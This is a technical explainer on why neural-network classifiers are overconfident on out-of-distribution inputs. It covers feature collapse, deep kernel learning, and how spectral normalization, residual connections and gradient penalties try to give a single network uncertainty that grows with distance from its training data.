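# Feature collapse and distance-aware uncertainty from a single neural network

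## Why should a model's uncertainty grow with distance from its training data?

A neural-network classifier gives each input a probability for every class in a fixed list. Distance-aware uncertainty methods are ways of building the network so that it is more uncertain about inputs far from its training data. The need for these methods is easy to see in a classifier with very few classes.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, trained a network on 6,000 photographs from two Korean emergency departments to distinguish urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection). It classified 96 of 100 photographs from a third hospital correctly. The network always outputs the most probable of its three classes, so if a patient's leg were red and swollen from deep vein thrombosis (a blood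 clot), the output would still be one of the three skin diagnoses. All the photographs in the study came from patients with one of the three diseases, so the results do not show how confident the network would be in that wrong diagnosis.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases, then showed it a flower. The network put nearly all its probability on one of the five leaf classes. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, collected 33 tumor samples that lay outside the training data of a classifier already in clinical use and that the classifier had failed on. The clot, the flower and the tumors are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they come from a source or class that the training data did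 not cover.

### What a softmax probability measures

A classifier of this sort has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer before the last, turns an input into a vector of numbers called features. The output layer multiplies the features by one weight vector per class to get a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the outputs are positive and add up to one, whether the input is a leaf or a flower.

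In principle, a flower could still get an even split, with 20% for each of the five classes. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, explain why this isn't guaranteed. The logits depend on where the features fall relative to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, and not on their distance from the training data. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the softmax gives them 88% and 12%. Multiplying the features by five may carry the input well past anything in the training set. If the output layer adds no constant terms, the logits become 10 and 0, and the softmax gives the leading class 99.995%. Confidence rises because the input has moved away from the boundary, even though it has also moved away from the data.

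### Epistemic uncertainty, ensembles and Gaussian processes

Not all uncertainty ought to behave this way or that with distance. A photograph may be ambiguous between hives and cellulitis however many such photographs the network has seen. That is aleatoric uncertainty, due to noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not reduce it. The network's ignorance about blood clots is epistemic uncertainty: it comes from a lack of data, and photographs of clots would reduce it. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, write the split for a numerical prediction y as

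Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var[E(y | x, θ)]

where D is the training data, θ stands for the model's parameters, and the outer average and variance run over all the parameter settings that remain plausible given D. The first term is the noise that every plausible model agrees is there. The second is how far the plausible models disagree about the answer, and this epistemic term is the one that should grow with distance.

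Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modeling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a rash that is ambiguous in a photograph may be clear once the model also receives the patient's temperature.

The most direct way to find out whether plausible models disagree is to train several. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. Their averaged output is the prediction, and their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods. Training and running M networks takes M times as much compute as a single network, though returns diminish beyond about five. Liu and colleagues observe that an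 ensemble can still be overconfident far from the data, because if every member is confident in the same wrong answer, the average is too.

A Gaussian process (GP) gets distance right by construction. It is a probability distribution over functions, and the user specifies it through a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs move together. The most common choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is

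k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

so that nearby inputs have nearly the same value and distant ones are almost unrelated. The length scale l sets what "nearby" means. Before it sees data the GP has variance σ² everywhere. Each observation subtracts some variance at a new input, and the amount depends on the kernel between the two.

With a single noise-free observation at distance d, and σ and l both equal to 1, the variance that remains is 1 − exp(−d²). That is 0 at the observation itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. With many observations the formula needs a matrix inverse, but Nemani and colleagues show that the logic carries over: as an input moves away from all the data, every kernel value shrinks toward zero, the observations subtract nothing, and the variance climbs back to its maximum. (It also stops there. Past a few length scales, far and very far look the same.)

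Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, compared a GP with several neural methods on two-dimensional toy problems, including a pair of interlocking crescents with 500 points per class. They describe the GP as the usual gold standard for such low-dimensional data. An ensemble of ten networks did not reproduce the GP's pattern of uncertainty. Part of the difference may come from the plotting, since the GP's map showed predictive variance and the ensemble's showed how close the predicted probability was to one half. When they redrew all the maps with the probability-based measure, the decision boundary stood out more.

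However, a plain GP tends to generalize poorly on photographs or text, because the usual kernels cannot adapt to the structure of high-dimensional data. This motivates using a network to extract features and measuring distance between those features.

### How to test an uncertainty score

Researchers test uncertainty scores in two ways and often report both results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn negative one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it.

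In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the positives are OOD inputs and the negatives are inputs like the training data. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the procedure of computing the uncertainty score for both kinds of input and measuring how well it separates them. In error detection, the positives are the inputs the model gets wrong and the negatives are those it gets right.

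A score can be excellent for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs but useless for detecting errors on familiar ones, or the reverse. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for every input from outside the training domain and 0 for every input inside it. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 1, but its AUROC for detecting errors on familiar inputs is 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers there the same score. Conversely, a softmax probability that drops on blurry or borderline leaves may catch many mistakes and still fail to flag cars. In Shah's experiment, the plain softmax score separated photographs of cars from apple leaves with an AUROC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

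The skin study contains a rough version of the error test. Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if the system set aside every photograph whose top probability fell below 0.80. It would set aside six of the hundred, including two of the four it got wrong, which had top probabilities of 0.69 and 0.73. It would keep the other two errors, which had top probabilities of 0.97 and 1.00. The study has no OOD test because its data contain no fourth condition.

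A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. In the skin study, the network gave 84 photographs a top probability of 1.00 and was right on 83 of them. That bin's gap of 0.012, weighted by its 0.84 share of the photographs, adds about 0.01 to the ECE. The total ECE was 0.02, which looks excellent.

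ECE measures calibration only on the inputs in the test set, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence is justified for the blood clot. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that a well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong when the inputs change. A low ECE doesn't even show that the model uses the photograph. Of the 100 test photographs, 64 showed hives, so a program that ignored the photograph and always predicted hives with 64% confidence would be right 64% of the time and have an ECE of exactly zero.

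The results of OOD tests also depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. A standard training set is CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including trucks. The usual far-OOD test set is SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers from Google Street View and looks very different from CIFAR-10. The near-OOD test set is CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but a different, longer list of classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10's trucks may therefore be tested on CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Liu and colleagues treat SVHN as the standard test and CIFAR-100 as the harder one.

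People judge near and far by eye, though. Shah classed flowers as near to apple leaves and cars as far from them, and expected the cars to be easier, but the two were about equally hard for most methods.

### The worst-case argument

So far the case for distance-aware uncertainty is that ordinary networks misbehave without it. In their 2020 paper and its fuller 2022 version, Liu and colleagues make the stronger argument that a model cannot have the best possible worst-case performance unless it can detect whether an input lies inside its training domain.

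They begin by restricting the loss to strictly proper scoring rules, which only the true probabilities minimize. This excludes ECE because, as the hives program illustrates, a prediction can minimize ECE without being the truth. One strictly proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the correct class counts as 1 and the others as 0.

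One would like to minimize the expected loss over every input the model might meet. But the training data come only from inside the domain. Even an infinite amount of them reveals nothing about the labels outside, unless one assumes that outside resembles inside. Liu and colleagues decline to assume it. They set up a game in which the model picks its predictions p and an opponent, by convention "nature", then picks the true label probabilities p*. Nature must match the training data inside the domain and may do anything at all outside it. The model's aim is to keep the worst outcome as mild as possible:

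minimize over p the maximum over p* of S(p, p*)

where S is the expected loss. With K classes, the solution is

p(y | x) = p(y | x, inside) · P(inside) + (1/K) · P(outside)

Inside the domain, use what the model has learned. Outside, give every class the same probability.

The proof splits the expected loss into a part from inside the domain and a part from outside, which can be handled separately because the two regions do not overlap. The learned prediction is taken as given inside the domain, so only the predictions outside it remain to be chosen. The worst-case label at each outside input can be chosen independently of the others, so it is enough to find the best prediction at a single input.

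For the Brier score, one can work this out by hand. If the true class is k, the loss is 1 − 2p_k plus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the worst case, the true class is the one to which the model gave the lowest probability. With K classes, that probability is at most 1/K and the sum of squares is at least 1/K, so the worst-case loss is at least 1 − 1/K. Only the uniform prediction achieves this minimum. With three classes, the uniform prediction loses 0.67 whichever class is true, while a prediction of 98%, 1% and 1% risks losing 1.94. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a family of losses called the Bregman scores, which includes both the Brier score and the log loss. They rely on a general theorem that the prediction with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, also has the lowest worst-case loss.

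The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a worst case in which the classes are all quite distinct and the truth is always whatever the model least expects. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that this makes the uniform answer conservative. A network that has learned "truck" and is shown a pickup truck would do better to favor "truck" than to spread its probability over cats and frogs. So the argument is weakest for near-OOD inputs, which are the hardest to detect.

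The blood clot example also doesn't fit the game, because nature always picks one of the K labels and deep vein thrombosis is none of the three. A uniform prediction is the closest a three-class softmax can get to "none of these", and a nurse would still need to know how to interpret it.

The argument shows that an optimal model must use P(inside), but it doesn't establish where that quantity comes from. It also doesn't strictly require uncertainty to grow with distance. If the edge of the training domain were known, uncertainty could jump there. But nobody knows where the edge is, and it seems reasonable to think that an input is less likely to be inside the farther it is from the training examples.

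### A definition in need of a distance

Liu and colleagues turn this into a formal property. A model is distance aware if some summary u(x) of its prediction, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND))

Here v is a monotonic function, X_IND is the training domain, and d(x, X_IND) is the average distance d_X(x, x′) over training inputs x′. The 2020 version averages the squared distance instead.

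Average distance to the training data can fail to distinguish an input among the data from one far from all of it. Suppose half the training inputs are at −10 on a line and half are at +10. An input at +10 has an average distance of 10, and so does an input at 0, in the middle of the gap. With squared distances, the average is 200 at +10 and only 100 at 0, so the input in the gap counts as closer to the data. A GP with a length scale of 1 sensibly has almost no variance at +10 and almost the maximum at 0, so the model Liu and colleagues offer as their classic example does not strictly meet their definition. It is more useful to require only that uncertainty rise as an input moves away from the training examples around it.

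The larger gap is that neither the definition nor the worst-case argument specifies the metric d_X. The definition asks for a "suitable" metric, one that reflects meaningful differences between inputs. For sentences, this would be similarity of meaning rather than the number of letters changed. The choice of metric can decide the result. Alom and colleagues took a network trained on sarcomas, tumors of bone and soft tissue, and used its features to detect brain tumors as OOD. Average distance to the five nearest training samples gave an AUROC of 0.97. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a sample lies from the center of the training data after allowing for their spread, gave 0.61 on the same features.

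Both measures use the distance between feature vectors, so they depend on what information the feature extractor has kept. If the network maps a brain tumor to nearly the same features as a sarcoma, which is feature collapse, both measures give a distance close to zero.

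## How do trained networks come to place novel inputs among familiar ones?

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. It is most harmful when one input is novel and the other familiar, as when a network gives a novel brain tumor the features of a sarcoma.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, with a small chance of being flipped by noise, and x₂ is unrelated to the label. The most accurate classifier therefore uses only x₁. Suppose a network has learned that classifier, and its feature extractor h outputs x₁.

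The input (1, 1000) is far from everything in the training set, because its second number is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. But the network gives it a feature of 1, the same as for the ordinary input (1, 0), which is 1,000 away.

Nothing applied after the feature extractor can repair this, because if h(x) = h(x′), then g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) for every function g, including a softmax layer, a GP or the distance to the nearest training example. The input still contains the value of x₂, and some earlier layers of a deeper network might preserve it, but a method that uses only the final features cannot recover it.

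The same thing can happen in a network not designed to fail. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to separate two round clusters of points in two dimensions, then passed a grid of unrelated points through its feature extractor. The network mapped the whole grid onto a single line, and one marked point that had been well away from both clusters ended up on top of one of them.

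### Overconfidence can also come from the output layer

A network can be overconfident about a novel input even when its features are far from those of the training data, because softmax confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary. A very common type of network is built from linear layers and ReLUs (rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input to such a network pushes its confidence toward 100%.

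Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Inside each region the logits are Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a vector of constants. As a number α grows, the scaled input αx moves outward in a straight line. It cannot return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex. There are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one and stays there.

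From that point on, the gap between any two logits changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical rows in V, one logit's lead over the others keeps growing in almost every direction, and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides every logit by the same constant, slows this but doesn't prevent it.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so images can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Hein and colleagues still tested the effect of scaling by multiplying images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, almost all the images still got more than 95% confidence. The CIFAR-10 network was less confident on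 real photographs of house numbers from SVHN, where its average top probability was 0.80, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 itself.

The two-feature network shows how this failure differs from feature collapse. Suppose its logits are 2x₁ for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. We can compare its softmax with a GP that takes the same feature as input and has a length scale of 1 and plenty of training data.

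| Input | Feature | Softmax probability of the positive class | GP variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 1 | 88% | near zero |
| (1000, 0), novel | 1000 | almost exactly 100% | near its maximum |
| (1, 1000), novel | 1 | 88% | near zero |

Replacing the softmax with a GP fixes the second row but not the third. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the softmax, with the same result. It proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence and that, in ReLU networks, the extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. But the extra class is also computed from the features, so it cannot separate (1, 1000) from (1, 0).

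Liu and colleagues tested the two fixes separately on their interlocking crescents. When they constrained the feature extractor but kept an ordinary output layer, the features stayed apart, but the network was still confident far from the data. When they put a GP on an unconstrained feature extractor, the network also remained confident in some regions, especially near the OOD points, because those points had nearly the same features as familiar ones. Only the network with both changes had low confidence away from the training data.

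### Ordinary training has no reason to prevent collapse

Most classifiers minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the two-feature problem, a network that already uses x₁ cannot lower its expected loss by using x₂ as well, so the loss is the same whether the features preserve x₂ or drop it. Other parts of training can then determine whether x₂ is kept. For instance, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks any weight that isn't helping to reduce the loss.

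Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a classifier may even do better on its training distribution by exploiting spurious correlations and discarding much of the rest of the input. For example, a network that can recognize ships by the water around them doesn't need to represent the shape of the hull. Long training also tends to draw the features of each class toward a single point, a state known as neural collapse.

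Dropping information is sometimes correct. In their 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues explain that if x₂ is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 is alarming and the model should flag it, but the model is right to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which inputs should count as novel.

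### Deep kernel learning can make collapse profitable

Deep kernel learning (DKL) puts a GP on top of a network's features and trains the two together. The GP's uncertainty depends on the distances between features. But training also changes those features, and two papers from 2021 argue that the usual training objective favors bringing them closer together.

For a regression problem with N training inputs, the objective is the log marginal likelihood, the log of the probability that the model assigns to the training targets y after averaging over all the functions in the GP:

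log p(y) = −½ log|K + σₙ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y + constant

K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between the features of every pair of training inputs, σₙ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, and the bars denote a determinant. The first term is usually called the complexity penalty and the second the data fit. Early work on DKL relied on the complexity penalty to prevent overfitting.

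Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, begin by factoring out the overall scale of the kernel, σ_f². Write K = σ_f²K̂ and σₙ² = σ_f²σ̂ₙ², and let A stand for K̂ + σ̂ₙ²I. The objective becomes

log p(y) = −(N/2) log σ_f² − ½ log|A| − yᵀA⁻¹y / (2σ_f²) + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to σ_f² to zero gives σ_f² = yᵀA⁻¹y / N. At that value, the data-fit term equals −N/2 whatever the network's weights. In a toy problem with 200 data points, the data-fit term settled near −100 in all five training runs.

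Ober and colleagues argue that training improves the objective mainly by shrinking log|A|, since the data fit ends up at the same value regardless. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) connect this to feature collapse. Two inputs with the same features have identical rows in K̂, which makes its determinant zero.

With two inputs and an RBF kernel of length scale 1, the determinant is 1 − ρ². Here ρ = exp(−d²/2) is the correlation between the function's values at two feature vectors a distance d apart. The determinant is 0.98 at d = 2 and 0.01 at d = 0.1. If the noise is close to zero, −½ log|A| rises from 0.01 to 2.3 as d falls from 2 to 0.1, and it keeps rising without limit as d shrinks further.

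Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found a gap in this argument. (Wilson and three co-authors introduced the method under that name in 2016.) The best value of σ_f² depends on the network's weights, so one can't treat it as fixed while the determinant shrinks. Substituting it back leaves, apart from constants,

−(N/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y / N) − ½ log|A|

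and the first term still measures how well the features account for the targets. They add that the original argument would apply equally to an ordinary GP, which could always shrink the determinant by choosing an enormous length scale. In practice ordinary GPs don't do this, or their fits would look almost like straight lines.

The objection is correct, but the two-point case shows that an important part of the original argument still holds. With zero noise and both targets equal to 1, the corrected objective is ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). Moving the features from a distance of 2 to a distance of 0.1 raises it from 0.14 to 3.00. If the targets are 1 and −1, the sign flips, and the same move lowers it from −0.14 to −3.00. So the objective favors merging inputs whose targets agree and penalizes merging those whose targets differ. Merging inputs whose targets agree is still feature collapse of the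 kind in the first example, where everything irrelevant to the label disappears.

The experiments suggest that larger models can go further. In the toy problem, Ober and colleagues found correlations close to 1 between all the points they plotted, and runs with less correlation ended with a worse marginal likelihood. Wilson and colleagues reply that DKL has many successful applications and needs careful training, for example training the network first and then freezing it, but they present no new experiments that contradict these findings.

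Ober and colleagues also found that DKL can work well, but they attribute this to the randomness of training on small batches of data. When they doubled the batch size for predicting age from photographs of faces, the training objective (a lower bound on the marginal likelihood) improved from 1.03 to 1.43, but the average log-likelihood on test photographs fell from −4.74 to −10.43.

Two more steps separate this mathematics from an overconfident image classifier. The first is that K contains only training inputs, so the objective doesn't directly determine where the network maps novel inputs. Any effect on them has to come from what the network learns to ignore. To merge (1, −2) with (1, 2), it must stop responding to x₂ over that range, and it may then map (1, 1000) to the same place. This mechanism is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

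The second is that the result about the data fit holds for regression. For classification, Ober and colleagues argue similarly that once a network classifies its training data almost perfectly, the ordinary loss is near zero, but training can still improve the DKL objective by making points more correlated. On 5,000 handwritten digits, joint training overfitted significantly, while a GP on a frozen, pretrained network did not and had the best test accuracy by a small margin.

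### The test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

In their 2021 paper on feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two DKL methods on CIFAR-10, with and without constraints on the feature extractor, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN. The two methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, differ mainly in how they approximate the GP.

| Method | AUROC without constraints (VGG-19) | AUROC with constraints (Wide ResNet) | Accuracy without and with |
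|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6%, 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7%, 95.6% |

Without constraints, SV-DKL classified familiar images well, but its uncertainty was no better than chance at distinguishing them from images of house numbers. A model with a GP output layer can therefore be accurate on familiar inputs and still fail to detect unfamiliar ones.

It is much weaker evidence that the constraints caused the difference, because the constrained and unconstrained networks had different architectures. The unconstrained networks were VGG-19s, and the constrained ones were Wide ResNets with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Wide ResNets also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. These connections are part of the intended constraint, but Wide ResNets are also better classifiers in general, by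 about two percentage points here.

The paper is missing a comparison with a Wide ResNet that uses DKL without spectral normalization. Its closest comparison is a standard Wide ResNet with a softmax, which scored 0.932, more than half of the way from GPDNN's 0.876 to the paper's 0.958. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) also acknowledges that residual connections may contribute to good performance even without spectral normalization. Its illustration of collapse changes the architecture and the normalization together. The features of handwritten digits and clothing overlapped in the older LeNet and VGG-16, and separated better in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization.

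Architecture can't fully explain SV-DKL's AUROC of 0.498 either, since GPDNN reached 0.876 with the same VGG-19 design. Training with SV-DKL may have collapsed the features much further, or its fixed-grid approximation to the GP may have worked badly on them. The AUROC alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues has a cleaner comparison, using the same ResNet-18 with and without the constraint. The model measures the distance from an input's features to the center of each class. The constraint is a gradient penalty, an extra term in the loss that keeps the output from changing too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. Adding it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. The same architecture with an ordinary softmax had an AUROC of 0.906, higher than the distance-based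 model without the penalty.

However, a better AUROC doesn't prove that the penalty works by preventing collapse. The authors call their explanation speculative, because at any input the penalty controls the slope in only one direction. In the two-feature problem, the network could satisfy the penalty with its slope along x₁ and still ignore x₂. The gain was also much smaller on an easier pair of datasets, with clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the novel ones. The AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty, 0.955 at the best setting and 0.934 at the strongest.

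## Can spectral normalization and residual connections keep different inputs apart?

The constraints in those experiments are attempts to make the feature extractor bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither shrinks nor stretches distances by more than fixed factors. A map h is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants L₁ and L₂, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂, such that

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. If L₁ were 0.1, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) from the two-feature problem would have features at least 100 apart. The upper bound limits how far a small change can move the features, so a little noise in a photograph can't send it to a distant part of feature space. The smallest L₂ that works is the map's Lipschitz constant.

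Most training techniques control only the upper bound, which is not enough to keep different inputs apart, because a map that sends every input to the same point satisfies it for any L₂.

### One residual block, and then twelve

Residual connections supply the lower bound. A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where the branch g consists of a few ordinary layers. Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most a, with a below 1. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound:

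‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a) ‖x − x′‖

The reverse triangle inequality, ‖u + v‖ ≥ ‖u‖ − ‖v‖, gives the lower one:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − a) ‖x − x′‖

The branch can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs. In the two-feature problem, the worst branch is g(x₁, x₂) = (0, −a·x₂). The block then leaves x₁ unchanged and multiplies x₂ by 1 − a. With a = 0.9, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are still 100 apart after the block. If a were 1, the block would output (x₁, 0) and the two inputs would merge.

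A deep network applies many blocks in a row, and the factors multiply. Liu and colleagues state the result for a whole network, on the condition that its input and its features have the same number of dimensions. Their network for the interlocking crescents had 12 residual layers. For 12 blocks, the guarantees are:

| Limit on each branch, a | Lower factor, (1 − a)¹² | Upper factor, (1 + a)¹² |
|---|---|---|
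| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | about 2,200 |

With a = 0.9, the guarantee is very weak. If all 12 blocks shrink x₂ as much as they can, (1, 0) and (1, 1000) end up 10⁻⁹ apart, and a GP with a length scale of 1 would treat them as the same point.

A trained network may stay far from this worst case, but the guarantee covers only the worst case. A much smaller *a* brings the factors closer to 1, but the blocks then barely change their input. Liu and colleagues warn that too strict a limit pushes the network toward the identity map and hurts its accuracy.

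### Limiting the branches during training

Spectral normalization is the usual way to limit a branch's Lipschitz constant. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the layer ReLU(Wx + b) has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the spectral norm of W.

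At each training step, power iteration estimates the spectral norm of W. It multiplies a vector by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns toward the direction that W stretches most, and the length of W times the vector approaches the spectral norm. For example, if W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, one round starting from (1, 1) already gives an estimate of 3.00.

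If the estimate λ̂ exceeds a chosen coefficient c, the training code replaces W with cW/λ̂; otherwise it leaves W unchanged. With c = 0.9, the rescaled version of the matrix above would multiply the coordinates by 0.9 and 0.15. In a network without residual connections, this rescaling would make collapse worse, because it shrinks the second coordinate too. In a residual block, the skip connection still carries both coordinates forward.

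Several details weaken the limit in practice. If a branch contains two layers and each has a limit of c, the limit for the branch is c². A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is very large. In their 2021 paper on feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues applied power iteration exactly to fully connected layers and to convolutions that cover one pixel at a time. For larger convolutions, they used an approximation that can underestimate the norm. If the true norm is 1.2 and the estimate is 1.0, rescaling to c = 0.9 leaves a norm of 1.08.

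Batch normalization causes a larger problem. It divides each channel of a feature map by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale γ, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across the channels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these ratios in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalization. About 95% were above 1, and the largest were around 12. A convolution with a norm of 0.9 followed by a channel with a ratio of 12 can stretch distances almost elevenfold. Liu and colleagues' original method normalized only the convolutions, while van Amersfoort and colleagues also rescaled γ.

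Practitioners set c above 1, which is the most important departure from the theory. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) put the typical range at 3 to 6 in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3, the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy. Once a reaches 1, the lower factor 1 − a is zero or negative, so the inequality no longer excludes anything. The branch g(x) = −x is then allowed, and it makes the block output zero for every input. With c = 3, the upper bound still holds, but the argument that residual connections prevent collapse no longer works.

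So the case for spectral normalization has to rest on experiments. Liu and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with a GP output layer, with and without spectral normalization, and averaged ten runs of each. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.964 without spectral normalization and 0.960 with it, and against CIFAR-100 it was 0.902 either way. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, spectral normalization raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.835 to 0.846, well within the variation between runs. Nearly all of the improvement over a plain softmax network on images came from the GP layer. The effect of spectral normalization was clearer on text. In a language model that sorted chatbot requests into 150 kinds, it raised the AUROC for detecting requests that fit none of them from 0.941 to 0.969.

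### Gradient penalties

The model in the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), has no hard limit on its layers. It has a penalty in the loss. Let K_c be a score between 0 and 1 for how close an input's features are to the center of class c. The penalty is

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input and λ sets the strength. It is two-sided, because it grows when the summed score changes too slowly as well as when it changes too quickly. A one-sided penalty, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), would be zero for a constant function. On the interlocking crescents, the one-sided version left blobs of high confidence sticking out beyond the data, much as training with no penalty did. The two-sided version removed them.

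On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the two-sided penalty produced the rise in AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 described earlier. The spread between runs was 0.032 without the penalty and 0.013 with it, so the gain is about twice the larger spread. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ without using any OOD images, by picking the value whose uncertainty scores best separated right answers from wrong ones on held-out CIFAR-10 images. The penalty slows training because every step has to differentiate through a gradient. An epoch took 103 seconds with it and 27 without.

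The penalty controls the slope in only one direction at each input, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried penalizing the gradients of the features themselves, which would be closer to the bi-Lipschitz condition. Computing those gradients exactly was too slow, and random estimates gave inconsistent results.

The benefit may also be specific to DUQ. When Liu and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to a Wide ResNet with a GP output layer, detection got worse. AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.939 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.835 to 0.777 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The penalty may help DUQ more because DUQ's loss pulls every training image toward the center of its class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that this encourages collapse, so there would be more of it for the penalty to prevent.

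### Invertible networks and networks that are bi-Lipschitz by design

Another option is to build the feature extractor entirely from invertible layers, so that no two different inputs have exactly the same features. But invertibility is weaker than the bi-Lipschitz condition. For example, multiplying every input by 10⁻¹² is invertible, but the resulting features are practically identical.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried an invertible feature extractor in their 2020 paper. It worked well on the crescents, but on higher-dimensional data they could not get good accuracy or good uncertainty estimates. An invertible network also needs a lot of memory because it cannot discard dimensions. They concluded that reducing dimensions is an important part of why ordinary networks work.

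One type of invertible network stacks residual blocks whose branches all have Lipschitz constants below 1. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, argue that this design restricts what the network can compute. In one dimension, for instance, every such block is an increasing function, so no stack of them can represent y = −x. They also argue that limits set layer by layer are loose, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction by the maximum amount.

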